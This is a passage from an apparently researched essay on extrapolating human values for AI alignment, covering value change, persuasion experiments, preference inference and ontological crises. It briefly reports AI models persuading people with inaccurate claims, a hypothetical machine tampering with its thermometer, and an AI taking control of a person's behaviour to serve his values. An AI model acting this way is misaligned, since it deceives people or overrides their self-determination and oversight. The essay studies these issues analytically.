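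In *1. Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) discusses, in part, whether human values change in this way, and distinguishes three kinds of change. In Ammann's examples, Anna replaces a value when she becomes a vegetarian after deciding that animals matter morally. Bob develops a new value when he comes to care about compassion while still caring about courage. Clara refines a value when she decides that honesty rules out misleading people as well as lying to them. Ammann counts these as genuine changes only if they could have gone another way. Clara, for instance, might have concluded that white lies are acceptable. If she was always going to reach the same view of honesty, one could say that she had it in latent form from the start.

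Ammann doubts that latent values can explain most of what happens as people grow up. A child who hates all violence might become a pacifist, or might come to favour a strong state that keeps the peace by force. People also meet situations they have never thought about, and it's hard to believe they already had a hidden attitude to each one. In the toy model's terms, a latent value would give the same result whatever the order, while the result of a genuine change could depend on the order.

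The main views about extrapolation make different assumptions about whether order matters. Railton's view requires wishes to behave like the belief in the table, which was his big "if". Smith's and Parfit's views also require reflection to work rather like gathering evidence, or at least to correct the effects of an unlucky start. The argument that one person has many informed selves is strongest if values change as Fred's attachment does. Yudkowsky's procedure for the man with the bleach avoids the issue by replacing all the man's false beliefs at once. But Yudkowsky also used fifty years of growing up as a model, and those years would consist of experiences in some particular order. Callard can accept that order matters, since she thinks people help to make their own values.

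### What facts, films and the order of cases do to people

Experiments can show what happens when people receive some of the relevant facts, though never all of them. *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) reports randomized online surveys in the United States, with about 4,000 people in the main experiment. Before answering questions, one of two groups used interactive pages about inequality and taxes, which showed them where their income ranked and what they would have earned if all incomes had grown at the same rate since 1980. People who saw the pages were much more likely to call inequality a serious problem, but their views on income tax and on programmes for the poor barely changed. Support for the estate tax, however, more than doubled among people who had learned how few estates pay it.

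The result for the estate tax resembles Fred's mistake about the boxes, since many people seem to have opposed the tax because they thought it affected far more families than it does. The other results are harder to explain by ignorance. Kuziemko and colleagues attribute them partly to distrust of government. Someone can be shocked by inequality and still doubt that the government would spend more money well. To find out what this person would want with more knowledge, we would also have to know whether the distrust is justified, which a page about incomes can't show. The experiment also concerned policies, which people mostly want as means, so it gives little evidence about whether facts change people's ends.

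In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article, could watch an optional video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group.

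The students had received arguments, facts and perhaps vivid images, and then discussed them with other people, so the study couldn't show which of these had mattered. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, all 730 students read an argument for vegetarianism and discussed it, but only half of them saw a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no difference between the two groups. Among participants, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the larger purchases, while it stayed constant among students who had not taken part. The fall may have been greater among those who saw the film, but the study had receipts from only 113 of the students, too few to be sure.

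So the footage had no visible effect on what the students thought was right, but it may have affected what they bought. If that pattern is real, someone predicting an informed student's wishes would get a different answer by asking for her opinion than by watching what she buys in the canteen. Denny's case is similar, because he would give up the piano only if he pictured the lives.

Studies of moral judgement test the effect of order more directly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral puzzles to 324 philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside academia. Two of the puzzles involved saving five people from a runaway trolley, either by pushing a man in front of it or by turning a switch to divert it towards a man on another track. People who considered the push first tended to judge the switch more harshly. Order affected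 the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of it. The order of the earlier puzzles also affected how many philosophers endorsed these principles.

The answers about principles are the most informative for extrapolation, because by then all the philosophers had seen the same puzzles, only in different orders, like the two Freds at the end of the toy model. Verdicts on the first puzzle can differ between the groups because one group has seen less.

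In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of each case. This did not reduce the order effects, which were also no smaller among philosophers who said they specialized in these issues or already had a stable opinion about them. An informed self could know about order effects and try to correct for them, but knowing the puzzles well does not seem to have helped these philosophers. But the effects arose within a few minutes of answering a survey, so they don't show that starting with a different case would change the views philosophers reach after years on the trolley problem.

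### When a change is insight and when it is manipulation

If some changes in a person's values depend on what they happen to read or live through, a theorist needs to know which of these changes an extrapolation should include. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He could see the book as brainwashing or as a more compelling vision of life, and he knows that he would see it the second way after reading it. Carlsmith also imagines a machine that produces bliss. People who use it come to think that such experiences are the highest good, because their brains receive very strong reward signals. But food, travel and love also affect people through reward signals, so the machine may differ from them only in how strong its signals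 are.

One possible test is whether the process would have worked with any message. If an orator could have persuaded the altruist of anything, the altruist's conversion to egoism is little evidence for egoism. Carlsmith finds this test useful but incomplete. People become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call this manipulation. The test also misses the novel, because a different book by the same author might convert nobody.

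Ammann proposes judging a change in values by how it came about, rather than by whether the new values are good. In one example, Daniel finds jazz dull but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts, and eventually loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that reveres it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same taste, but only Daniel's change seems legitimate. For Ammann, the main difference is how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. In an intermediate case, Finley starts with no opinion of jazz and becomes obsessed after an online service keeps recommending videos about it.

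This test explains more than the test of whether any message would have worked, but it works less well for people who deliberately give up control. When Fred made his friends promise not to help him leave the monastery, he freely chose a process he would be unable to stop. The egoist novel is also a problem, because the altruist can put it down whenever he likes. If he chooses to read it to the end, his conversion looks as legitimate as Daniel's by this test, even though he may feel beforehand that it would be a disaster.

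The test is even harder to apply to an extrapolation, because whoever runs a model of Daniel decides what the modelled Daniel hears, whereas the real Daniel chose his own concerts. One could let the modelled Daniel hear only what the real Daniel would have sought out. That would respect his choices, but it would leave the modelled Daniel ignorant of anything the real one would never have thought to look for.

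### Persuasion by AI

Recent experiments on AI persuasion show how hard it can be for people to recognize that they are being manipulated. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with AI models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement before and after. In each conversation, the model followed a randomly chosen strategy. Telling it to give facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two psychological strategies, appealing to people's moral values and drawing them out about their experiences, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point.

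People seemed to respond to information more than to psychological technique, but the models became less accurate when they gave more information. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, and 78 per cent of the time otherwise. Choosing replies with a system trained to predict persuasion made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

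This trade-off does not show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive. Such a small rise makes this a weak test. Across all their conditions, they also found no sign that false claims made a model more persuasive once they controlled for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model makes more mistakes when it produces many claims quickly. If so, an extrapolation could in principle remove the false claims and keep most of the persuasive effect.

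Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues and could win large bonuses. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI did not close the gap, but it closed when the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. So the form of the facts includes how fast they arrive, as well as whether they come in words or pictures.

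People in these conversations could barely tell true claims from false ones. The number of false claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied. The feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as closely with false claims as with true ones. This matters for any procedure that asks a changed person whether the change was an insight, because the feeling of insight appears to follow the amount of information rather than its truth.

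Ammann's test gives an unclear result for these conversations. Participants could leave after the second exchange, so they kept some control, but they couldn't use it well without knowing which claims were false. The AI does worse on the test of whether any message would have worked. The 2025 issues included both liberal and conservative positions, and the same strategy worked across them, so an AI could presumably have used it to persuade many people of the opposite position.

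Removing every false claim would not fix this, because a model could still give Fred 37 true reasons to enter the monastery and none to stay out. Full information would at least include the reasons to stay out. The simplest remedy is to have the model argue for both sides, though someone then has to decide which side goes first.

Most of the changes also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. An extrapolation based on people's opinions at the end of the conversation would therefore predict a much larger change than one based on their opinions most of a year later. The later opinions aren't obviously a better guide, because people may have begun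 to think more clearly after hearing so many claims at once, or they may have forgotten good arguments.

Another way to separate insight from manipulation is to tell people how their minds were changed and see whether the change lasts. A participant who learned that an AI had chosen every claim to support one side, and that some of the claims were false, might well want to reconsider. Knowing only that an AI wrote a message does not seem to be enough to prompt this, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling such messages did not make them less persuasive. A student who gave up meat after a philosophy class would probably not mind hearing that the article had been chosen to challenge her. But the reader of Carlsmith's novel knew exactly what it would do to him before he opened it, and if he is told again after finishing it, he can reply that good books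 are supposed to do this.

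## Why raising intelligence differs from supplying information

The students in the ethics classes and the people who talked with AI models all received something new to think about. But people also change their minds just by thinking for longer. Yudkowsky's formula covers both kinds of change, and knowing more is the easier of the two to describe.

### Replacing beliefs and rerunning the choice

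The man who mistakes bleach for water has beliefs about what is in the glass and values for the possible outcomes. Suppose he values a drink of water at 1, staying thirsty at 0 and a drink of bleach at −1,000, and is 99.99 per cent sure the glass holds water. Drinking then has an expected value of 0.9999 − 0.1, or about 0.9, so he drinks. An AI that knows about the bleach can change the probability of water to zero and leave his values alone. The expected value of drinking is then −1,000, so he puts the glass down.

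The AI changed only the probabilities, so we can easily say what stayed the same here. But the calculation assumes that the man sees everything that follows from what he believes, and nobody does. The person who plans to reach a banana with ropes and sticks already knows all he needs to know about bananas, ropes and teddy bears, but he hasn't put it together. Chess players are in the same position, since both know the rules and can see the board, which together determine the best moves.

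Suppose the person with the banana plan is Fred, and that a neighbour has spare bananas but not enough rope.

| Version of Fred | What he does |
|---|---|
| As he is | Builds the elaborate system of ropes and sticks |
| More facts: he hears about the neighbour | Builds the same system, because it doesn't occur to him to trade |
| More thought: he has another week | Uses three ropes and a teddy bear |
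| Both | Trades a length of rope for a banana |

The news about the neighbour makes no difference to Fred until he also has time to think, so we can't predict what he would do with both by testing each separately and adding up the effects.

All four Freds still want a banana, so we can treat thought as one more kind of information. An AI could tell Fred that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough to get a banana, and he could try the method and see that it works.

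This is much harder when thinking changes what someone wants for its own sake. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Cindy tries to increase the average well-being of everyone who exists, but she would switch to increasing the total if she learned more about what her principle implies. She could work out one such implication with arithmetic alone. If ten people all have terrible lives, at −100 each, adding an eleventh person at −90 raises the average from −100 to about −99.1. Cindy's principle therefore favours creating another terrible life, even though the total falls from −1,000 to −1,090.

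Cindy could have worked this out just by thinking. But the arithmetic doesn't require her to give up the principle, and an equally clever Cindy might decide to accept the result, especially since maximizing the total has unwelcome implications too. An AI can tell Fred the right answer about the ropes, but before it could give Cindy a similar answer, it would have to decide whether to listen to the Cindy who gives up the principle or the one who keeps it.

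### The same values, but smarter

The phrase "the same values, but smarter" has a clear meaning for some machines. For example, a simple chess program might judge positions by counting the pieces on each side. If it looks only one move ahead, it will capture a defended pawn with its queen. If it looks two moves ahead, it will avoid the capture because the opponent could then take the queen. The program judges positions by the same standard in both cases.

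Yudkowsky has something similar in mind for people, since he describes making them smarter as applying "straightforward transforms" to the thinking they already do. But when people think for longer, they look further ahead and also reconsider what they are looking for, as Cindy does. They have no separate store of values that an engineer could hold fixed while improving their thinking.

Defining intelligence more carefully does not solve this. Muehlhauser and Helm report that AI researchers have largely settled on defining machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. This definition does not specify the goals, so a machine with a written goal can become more intelligent while the goal stays the same. A machine that becomes extremely good at making paperclips need not ever stop making them. But checking whether a change had made Fred more intelligent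 in this sense would require knowing his goals, which the extrapolation was supposed to find out.

Muehlhauser and Helm also quote Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who warned in 1984 against assuming that people have well-defined wishes and merely have trouble expressing them. "Our goals themselves are ambiguous," he wrote.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI couldn't work out Fred's goals from his behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function, which scores how good each action would be in each situation, and a planner, which turns these scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. Even if an AI already knew what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function would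 fit that behaviour when combined with a suitable planner.

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and they find that some absurd explanations of Fred's behaviour are about as simple as any could be. He might be perfectly rational and value only doing exactly what he does. He might value nothing and just happen to behave this way. Or he might be perfectly irrational and always do what is worst by his own standards. Each explanation needs little more than a description of his behaviour, which every other explanation also has to reproduce.

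A believable explanation has to contain much more, such as how far an irrelevant number can raise the price Fred will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. For every believable explanation, there is another about as long in which all his values are reversed and he acts against them. The proofs assume a programming language that wasn't designed to favour one explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that believable explanations are more complex, but they give good reasons, including the long failure to find a simple way to tell people's values from their mistakes.

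The result matters for extrapolation because making Fred smarter would mean keeping his reward function and giving him a better planner. If he is already perfectly rational, the smarter Fred does exactly what Fred does now. If he values nothing, the smarter Fred might do anything. If he always does what is worst by his own standards, the smarter Fred avoids everything Fred does now.

More ordinary explanations of a person's behaviour can differ just as much in what they imply he wants. Suppose Fred spends 80 per cent of his evenings at the tavern and 20 per cent at home with a book. He may prefer the tavern and stay at home only when he loses track of time, in which case removing the error would send him to the tavern every night. Or he may prefer his book but go into the tavern out of habit because he passes it on his way home. Without that error, he would stay at home every night. Or he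 may like roughly this mix of company and quiet, in which case there is no error to remove and he should carry on as before.

Much of the software that learns from human choices avoids the question by using a formula called Boltzmann rationality. It sets the odds that Fred picks the tavern over home at *e*^(β*d*), where *d* is how much more he values the tavern and β is how reliably he acts on his values. His odds are 4 to 1, so β*d* is about 1.39. He could be fairly unreliable and value the tavern much more (β = 1, *d* = 1.39), or very reliable and value it only slightly more (β = 10, *d* = 0.139). Either way, raising β far enough sends him to the tavern every night.

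But this answer depends on the assumption that Fred's errors are random. Suppose habit adds a constant 2.39 to the exponent. Then a Fred with β = 1 who values his evenings at home 1 point more than the tavern also goes to the tavern 80 per cent of the time, since −1 + 2.39 is again 1.39. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the formula because people's errors are often systematic.

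One could also ask Fred what he would pay for an evening at the tavern. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) treats choices and valuations as two noisy measures of underlying preferences. If the underlying preference is the same in both tasks, its data imply that choices are noisier than valuations. Without that assumption, the data could instead mean that people want slightly different things when choosing and when naming a price. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) allows for the same ambiguity. If people weigh things differently when a question takes a different form, their commitments may have changed, or their way of expressing them, or both.

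*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour doesn't reveal a unique combination of rewards, beliefs and patience without further assumptions, but that some forecasts of behaviour under new conditions are the same for every combination that fits. For example, all three explanations of Fred's evenings predict that he will stay at home if the tavern closes for a week. However, they give different predictions of what he would do without his errors, which is the forecast that extrapolation needs.

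### Evidence and assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, and they give an example in which seeing how someone reached a decision would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. She calls. She may be trying to win Bob's money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confident manner that he does hold them. The two aims are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure Alice followed, we could see whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called expecting to win or to lose.

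Reading the procedure only helps if we know what its parts stand for, and nobody has labelled the parts of Alice's brain. We could also watch what she does after she has seen Bob's cards. That would satisfy most people, but only because they already assume that she isn't working against herself.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which values a person is likely to have. They think everyone relies on some, since people often agree about who is being irrational even though observation alone can't have taught them to. But in experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in 1974, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. So the judgements we would use to remove Fred's errors may contain errors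 too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more systematic assumption, called resource rationality, that many apparent errors come from a sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. If Fred goes into the tavern out of habit, he should choose differently when he has the time and energy to plan. Suppose he plans his week every Sunday and always writes "home" for every evening. This would suggest that he prefers his book, and under resource rationality the plan would count for more than the visits because he thought about it for longer.

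Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this approach may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea. They thought it extremely hard to apply and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The assumption seems reasonable in Fred's case, but it builds part of the conclusion into the method, because giving more weight to Fred's careful decisions already favors the more thoughtful Fred.

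Another approach is to infer some of a person's values from their other values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that an AI can do this because people want many things as means to other things. A woman who is saving for her daughter's education presumably doesn't want a global catastrophe, even if nobody has asked her. This approach works well for things that people want as means, but it is less useful for working out which ends they would keep on reflection. It also makes a mild normative assumption that people's wants follow sensibly from one another.

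If people learned from experience until their errors disappeared, an observer could find out what they prefer by waiting. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if the average loss from a person's mistakes shrinks towards zero, an observer can find out which action the person prefers in each situation, but in general can learn nothing about how the person ranks the other actions.

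But some biases don't fade. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how often each one succeeds. Suppose a café serves a good meal half the time, and a biased customer remembers every good meal correctly but remembers 60 per cent of the bad ones as good. The café then seems good to her 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 80 per cent of the time. An unbiased customer whose café really is good 80 per cent of the time has the same impressions. If the two customers' impressions match in this way for every café they could choose, an observer who sees only where they eat can never tell them apart.

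Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere, for example by making the café serve several bad meals in a row. A customer with confirmation bias, who discounts bad meals more when she is more confident in the café, will keep going back, while an unbiased customer will give up. The test would not expose the bias of a customer who notices every bad meal but overlooks some good ones, because she would react to the bad run just as an unbiased customer does.

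These theorems are about idealized learners who all want to succeed as often as possible. They show how an experiment could uncover a distorted belief once we know what counts as success, but they don't help us find out what someone wants to succeed at. An AI that used such tests would also have to make things go wrong for people on purpose.

Even an AI that correctly separated Fred's values from his errors could be dangerous, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out in an appendix. If Fred falls short of his own values, the AI can serve those values better by taking control of his behaviour. Their measure of whether an AI has overridden someone doesn't prevent this. It is based on how badly the person's resulting behaviour serves their values, so leaving Fred as he is also counts as overriding him. They admit that the measure doesn't capture self-determination. Making a model of Fred smarter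 at least leaves the actual Fred alone, though it doesn't settle what the AI should do with the result.

### When the concepts in a wish dissolve

Better understanding can also make a wish hard to interpret, even when the AI knows exactly what the wish was. In the bleach case, the man's values already covered drinking bleach, so the AI only had to change how likely that outcome was. But sometimes a new theory describes outcomes that the old values don't cover.

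De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things that a model of the world contains. He imagines a machine that keeps part of a room at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, but the machine then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. It has to work out what its goal now means before it can continue.

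A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, which a new theory doesn't change. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the room itself, and a machine whose goal depends only on readings might tamper with the thermometer.

His own proposal is to build a translation from the new model to the old one. In his example, a machine's model of a corridor has four positions, and the machine assigns the highest value to the right-hand end. Its corrected model has five. De Blanc's program looks for the matching of positions that lets each model best predict what happens in the other, including what the machine would see. It matches each new end with the same old end, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divides the new middle position about equally between the old second and third. The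 machine gives each new position the value of the old ones that match it, so it still heads for the right-hand end.

This is clearly the right answer for that goal. But suppose the machine had wanted to stand in the third position from the left. The same translation gives the fourth of the five positions a value of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the machine would go to the fourth. That is correct only if it wanted to be next to the right-hand end rather than two steps from the left. Both descriptions fitted the same position in the old corridor, and the structure of the corridors doesn't show which one the goal was about. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He suggests studying how people deal with such crises.

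Yudkowsky's Fred gives up the myth of celestial beings of pure energy but keeps his hope of hating nobody. Most people would translate the wish the same way, but a very literal translator might look for whatever in modern physics comes closest to a being of pure energy. You have to know why Fred admired the celestial beings to see why that would be foolish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that a bare preference for one thing over another doesn't show how it should extend to new cases, and that an AI needs to know the reasons behind it. Fred's wish can be translated because his reason for it survives the loss of the myth. The same would not be true for someone who prayed only to please a god she no longer believes in.

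*Natural Latents* (2025) sets out conditions under which one mind's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Roughly, a concept must capture what different parts of the world have in common, and it must be recoverable from more than one part. Temperature is a good candidate. We can measure it in either half of a room, and once we know it, measuring one half teaches us little more about the other. This gives some hope that de Blanc's machine might keep its concept of temperature after replacing its theory of atoms. But the result applies to minds that already make the same predictions, and a better-informed Fred would make different ones. Even if a concept survives, the person may not care about it as before. Someone who comes to understand honour as a way of keeping a good reputation can still recognize honourable acts, but may be less willing to die for honour.

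### What an ant would want

The larger the improvement, the harder it becomes to say whether the resulting wishes came from the person at all. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith asks what an ant would want if it had full information. An ant walking towards poisoned bait resembles the man with the bleach, and we can reasonably say that it would turn back if it could smell the poison. But an ant can't take in most facts. Someone would first have to give it a much larger memory, new concepts and a way of weighing distant consequences, and decide how all of these worked. One engineer might produce an ant devoted to the colony, and another might produce a solitary mathematician. Neither seems to reveal what the ant wanted all along. Carlsmith also asks what a rock would want, in which case the engineer would have to supply everything.

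Carlsmith calls this worry hazy, but we can make it a little more precise by imagining many engineers who enlarge the same mind in different ways. Wishes that appear in every version probably come from the original mind, and the engineers probably introduced the ones that vary with the design. If every enlarged Fred still loved his children, that would be fairly good evidence that the love came from the original Fred. The evidence would be weaker if the engineers had all copied the same design, since they might then all have installed the same wish.

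People differ from ants in ways that make their preferences easier to extrapolate. Fred already asks himself what he would think if he understood things better, and he can follow an argument, look for mistakes in it and say what sort of help he would like. Children also gain a great deal of mental capacity as they grow up, and few people think that growing up merely installs the wishes they have as adults. But billions of children have become adults, while no adult has ever become as far beyond human beings as human beings are beyond ants.

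### Wants about wants

The psychologist Keith Stanovich gives a reason to doubt that greater intelligence would help people resolve conflicts among their own desires. In a passage from his book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, reproduced in *Stanovich on CEV*, he describes John, who prefers to smoke but wishes he preferred not to. Stanovich says that John lacks rational integration, a term he borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Bees have no such conflict because they have no opinions about their desires. Stanovich argues that people often choose less consistently than bees partly because the struggle to bring their desires into line makes those desires less stable and easier for circumstances to sway. On his account, the ability to reflect causes some of the inconsistency that extrapolation is supposed to resolve.

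John can also ask which of his two preferences he prefers. If he sides with his wish not to want cigarettes, he has more reason to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If he sides with smoking, he probably won't try hard to quit, and in time he may stop wishing he didn't want cigarettes. Either answer could eventually bring all his preferences into agreement, leaving him either a non-smoker or a contented smoker.

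Stanovich thinks most people can manage only about three levels of such preferences. He says philosophers have tended to treat the highest level a person reaches as the true self. On that view, a more intelligent John might reach a seventh level and overturn what he decided at the third. Stanovich prefers Otto Neurath's comparison to sailors who must replace the rotten planks of their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they repair others. Any plank can be replaced. John can use his wish to quit to criticize his craving, and he can also use what he enjoys about smoking to question whether he really wants to quit. Stanovich admits that this may fail because the sailors might be standing on a rotten plank, since a higher-order preference can come from a harmful idea that John picked up from other people.

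One reader of the passage asked how to distinguish a real preference about preferences from a belief that one ought to have it. Because John has always heard that decent people wish they didn't want to smoke, he may sincerely say that he wishes this too. An AI that took him at his word would remove the craving from its model of him. The modeled John would then give up cigarettes, which the actual John enjoys, because of a wish the actual John may never have had.

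## What studies show about intelligence, reflection and preferences

Whether a more intelligent John would give up cigarettes is partly an empirical question, but nobody has greatly raised an adult's intelligence and observed the effect on their values. All the evidence is indirect, because researchers can only compare people who already differ in ability, compare siblings, or get people to think slightly more or less than usual for a few minutes.

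### Ability, risk and patience

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2010), in *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, studied a representative sample of about 1,000 German adults in their homes. They measured cognitive ability by giving people 90 seconds to match digits to unfamiliar symbols and 90 seconds to name as many animals as they could. About half the participants then chose between a safe sum, which rose in steps from 0 to 190 euros, and a lottery with an even chance of 300 euros or nothing. The rest chose between 100 euros now and a larger sum in a year. Each participant had a one in seven chance of receiving the money from one of their choices.

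People with higher scores took more risks and were more willing to wait. Ability had a correlation of −0.23 with risk aversion and −0.12 with impatience, so it explains only a small part of the differences between people. The median participant would have swapped the lottery for 80 euros. Participants one standard deviation higher in ability asked, on average, about 12 euros more for it and accepted an annual return of roughly 25 per cent for waiting, instead of 29 per cent. Both links remained when Dohmen and colleagues controlled for age, sex, education and income, though the evidence for the link with risk became weaker.

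They treat these results as correlations, since patient children may also put themselves in situations that develop their abilities. They discuss two ways ability might affect choices, with different implications for extrapolation. First, people may turn down a good bet because they consider it in isolation and forget that it is a small part of their lifetime wealth. Greater ability would then help them see what their existing wishes require. Second, people may have a cautious, short-sighted emotional system that deliberation holds in check. Greater ability would then strengthen one side of a conflict within the person, and someone would have to justify letting that side win.

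### Fewer mistakes or different preferences

Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, argue that mistakes could produce the link between ability and risk aversion even if ability were unrelated to people's preferences. They imagine Ann and Beth, who have the same attitude to risk, but Beth sometimes makes mistakes. Both work down a list of ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one that improves with each row, so Ann starts with the safer lottery and switches once. If she switches near the top, the riskier lottery is the right choice in most rows, so most of Beth's mistakes make her look cautious. If Ann switches near the bottom, most of Beth's mistakes make her look bold.

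Andersson and colleagues therefore gave Danish adults two lists. On the first, the safer lottery paid 30 or 50 crowns, while the riskier one paid 5 crowns or a sum that rose from 60 to 220. They chose the amounts on the second list so that people would switch lotteries later. The table shows what Ann and Beth would choose if both had the average attitude to risk that the researchers estimated and Beth chose at random in 40 per cent of the rows (an invented figure).

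| | Safe choices on the first list | Safe choices on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, who makes no mistakes | 3 | 6 |
| Beth, on average | 3.8 | 5.6 |

If people with high ability are like Ann, they should look bolder than others on the first list and more cautious on the second. The Danes' choices followed this pattern. Among the 1,756 people who completed the first list, those who solved more pattern puzzles made slightly fewer safe choices (a correlation of −0.07). Among the 1,142 who completed the second, they made slightly more (0.11). The correlation also changed sign among the 905 people who completed both lists, so a difference between the two groups can't explain the change.

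Andersson and colleagues then fitted a model with one number for a person's aversion to risk and another for how random their answers are. When they let only risk aversion vary with ability, people with higher ability seemed slightly less averse to risk. When they let both numbers vary, people with higher ability gave less random answers, and ability had no clear link with risk aversion. This shows that a real correlation between ability and choices can be weak evidence about preferences. It doesn't prove that ability and risk aversion are unrelated, and only about 11 per cent of the people invited completed the first experiment.

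Mistakes could also explain the German result for risk. Interviewers offered the safe sums in ascending order. Once someone took a safe sum and confirmed that they would take any higher one, the interviewer filled in the remaining rows, so an early mistake made the person look cautious. Someone who would really switch in the ninth row, but makes a mistake in 5 per cent of rows, has about a one in three chance of stopping too soon, unless the follow-up question makes them notice. However, when asked to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, which doesn't involve a list, people with higher ability also gave higher ratings.

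Mistakes can't explain why people with lower scores looked less patient. In the patience task, the interviewer stopped the first time someone chose to wait, so an early mistake made a person look more patient. Such mistakes may even have hidden part of the difference.

Whether a choice reflects a mistake or a preference matters a great deal for extrapolation. Andersson and colleagues mention that people with low cognitive ability are less likely to own shares. If this is because they make mistakes, they might buy some if they made fewer. If they dislike risk, they still wouldn't, and urging them to invest would go against their wishes. The researchers could separate mistakes from preferences only by assuming that each person has one stable attitude to risk and that mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable.

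### Comparing siblings

People who differ in ability have often grown up in different homes, which may have shaped what they want. Comparing siblings removes much of this difference in upbringing. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) used data from over 300 Minnesota families, many with adopted children. The children took an IQ test at about 15 and answered questions about politics at about 32.

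In the whole sample, which included some of the parents, people whose IQ was one standard deviation higher were on average 0.35 standard deviations further left on a combined political scale. When Edwards and colleagues compared siblings with each other, the difference was 0.26. The sibling with the higher IQ also tended to be 0.35 standard deviations less authoritarian and 0.28 more socially liberal. A larger Swedish study that they cite, of around 700 siblings, also found that the effect was about the same size within families.

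Siblings usually grow up in the same neighbourhood, and their parents' politics and family income are the same, so these can't explain why one is further to the left than the other. But siblings can have different friends, teachers and illnesses, any of which might affect both test scores and politics. They also differ in personality, including openness to new experiences, which tends to be higher in more intelligent people and is linked to political views. Intelligence may affect politics partly by making people more open, but if something else causes both intelligence and openness, comparing siblings overstates the effect of intelligence.

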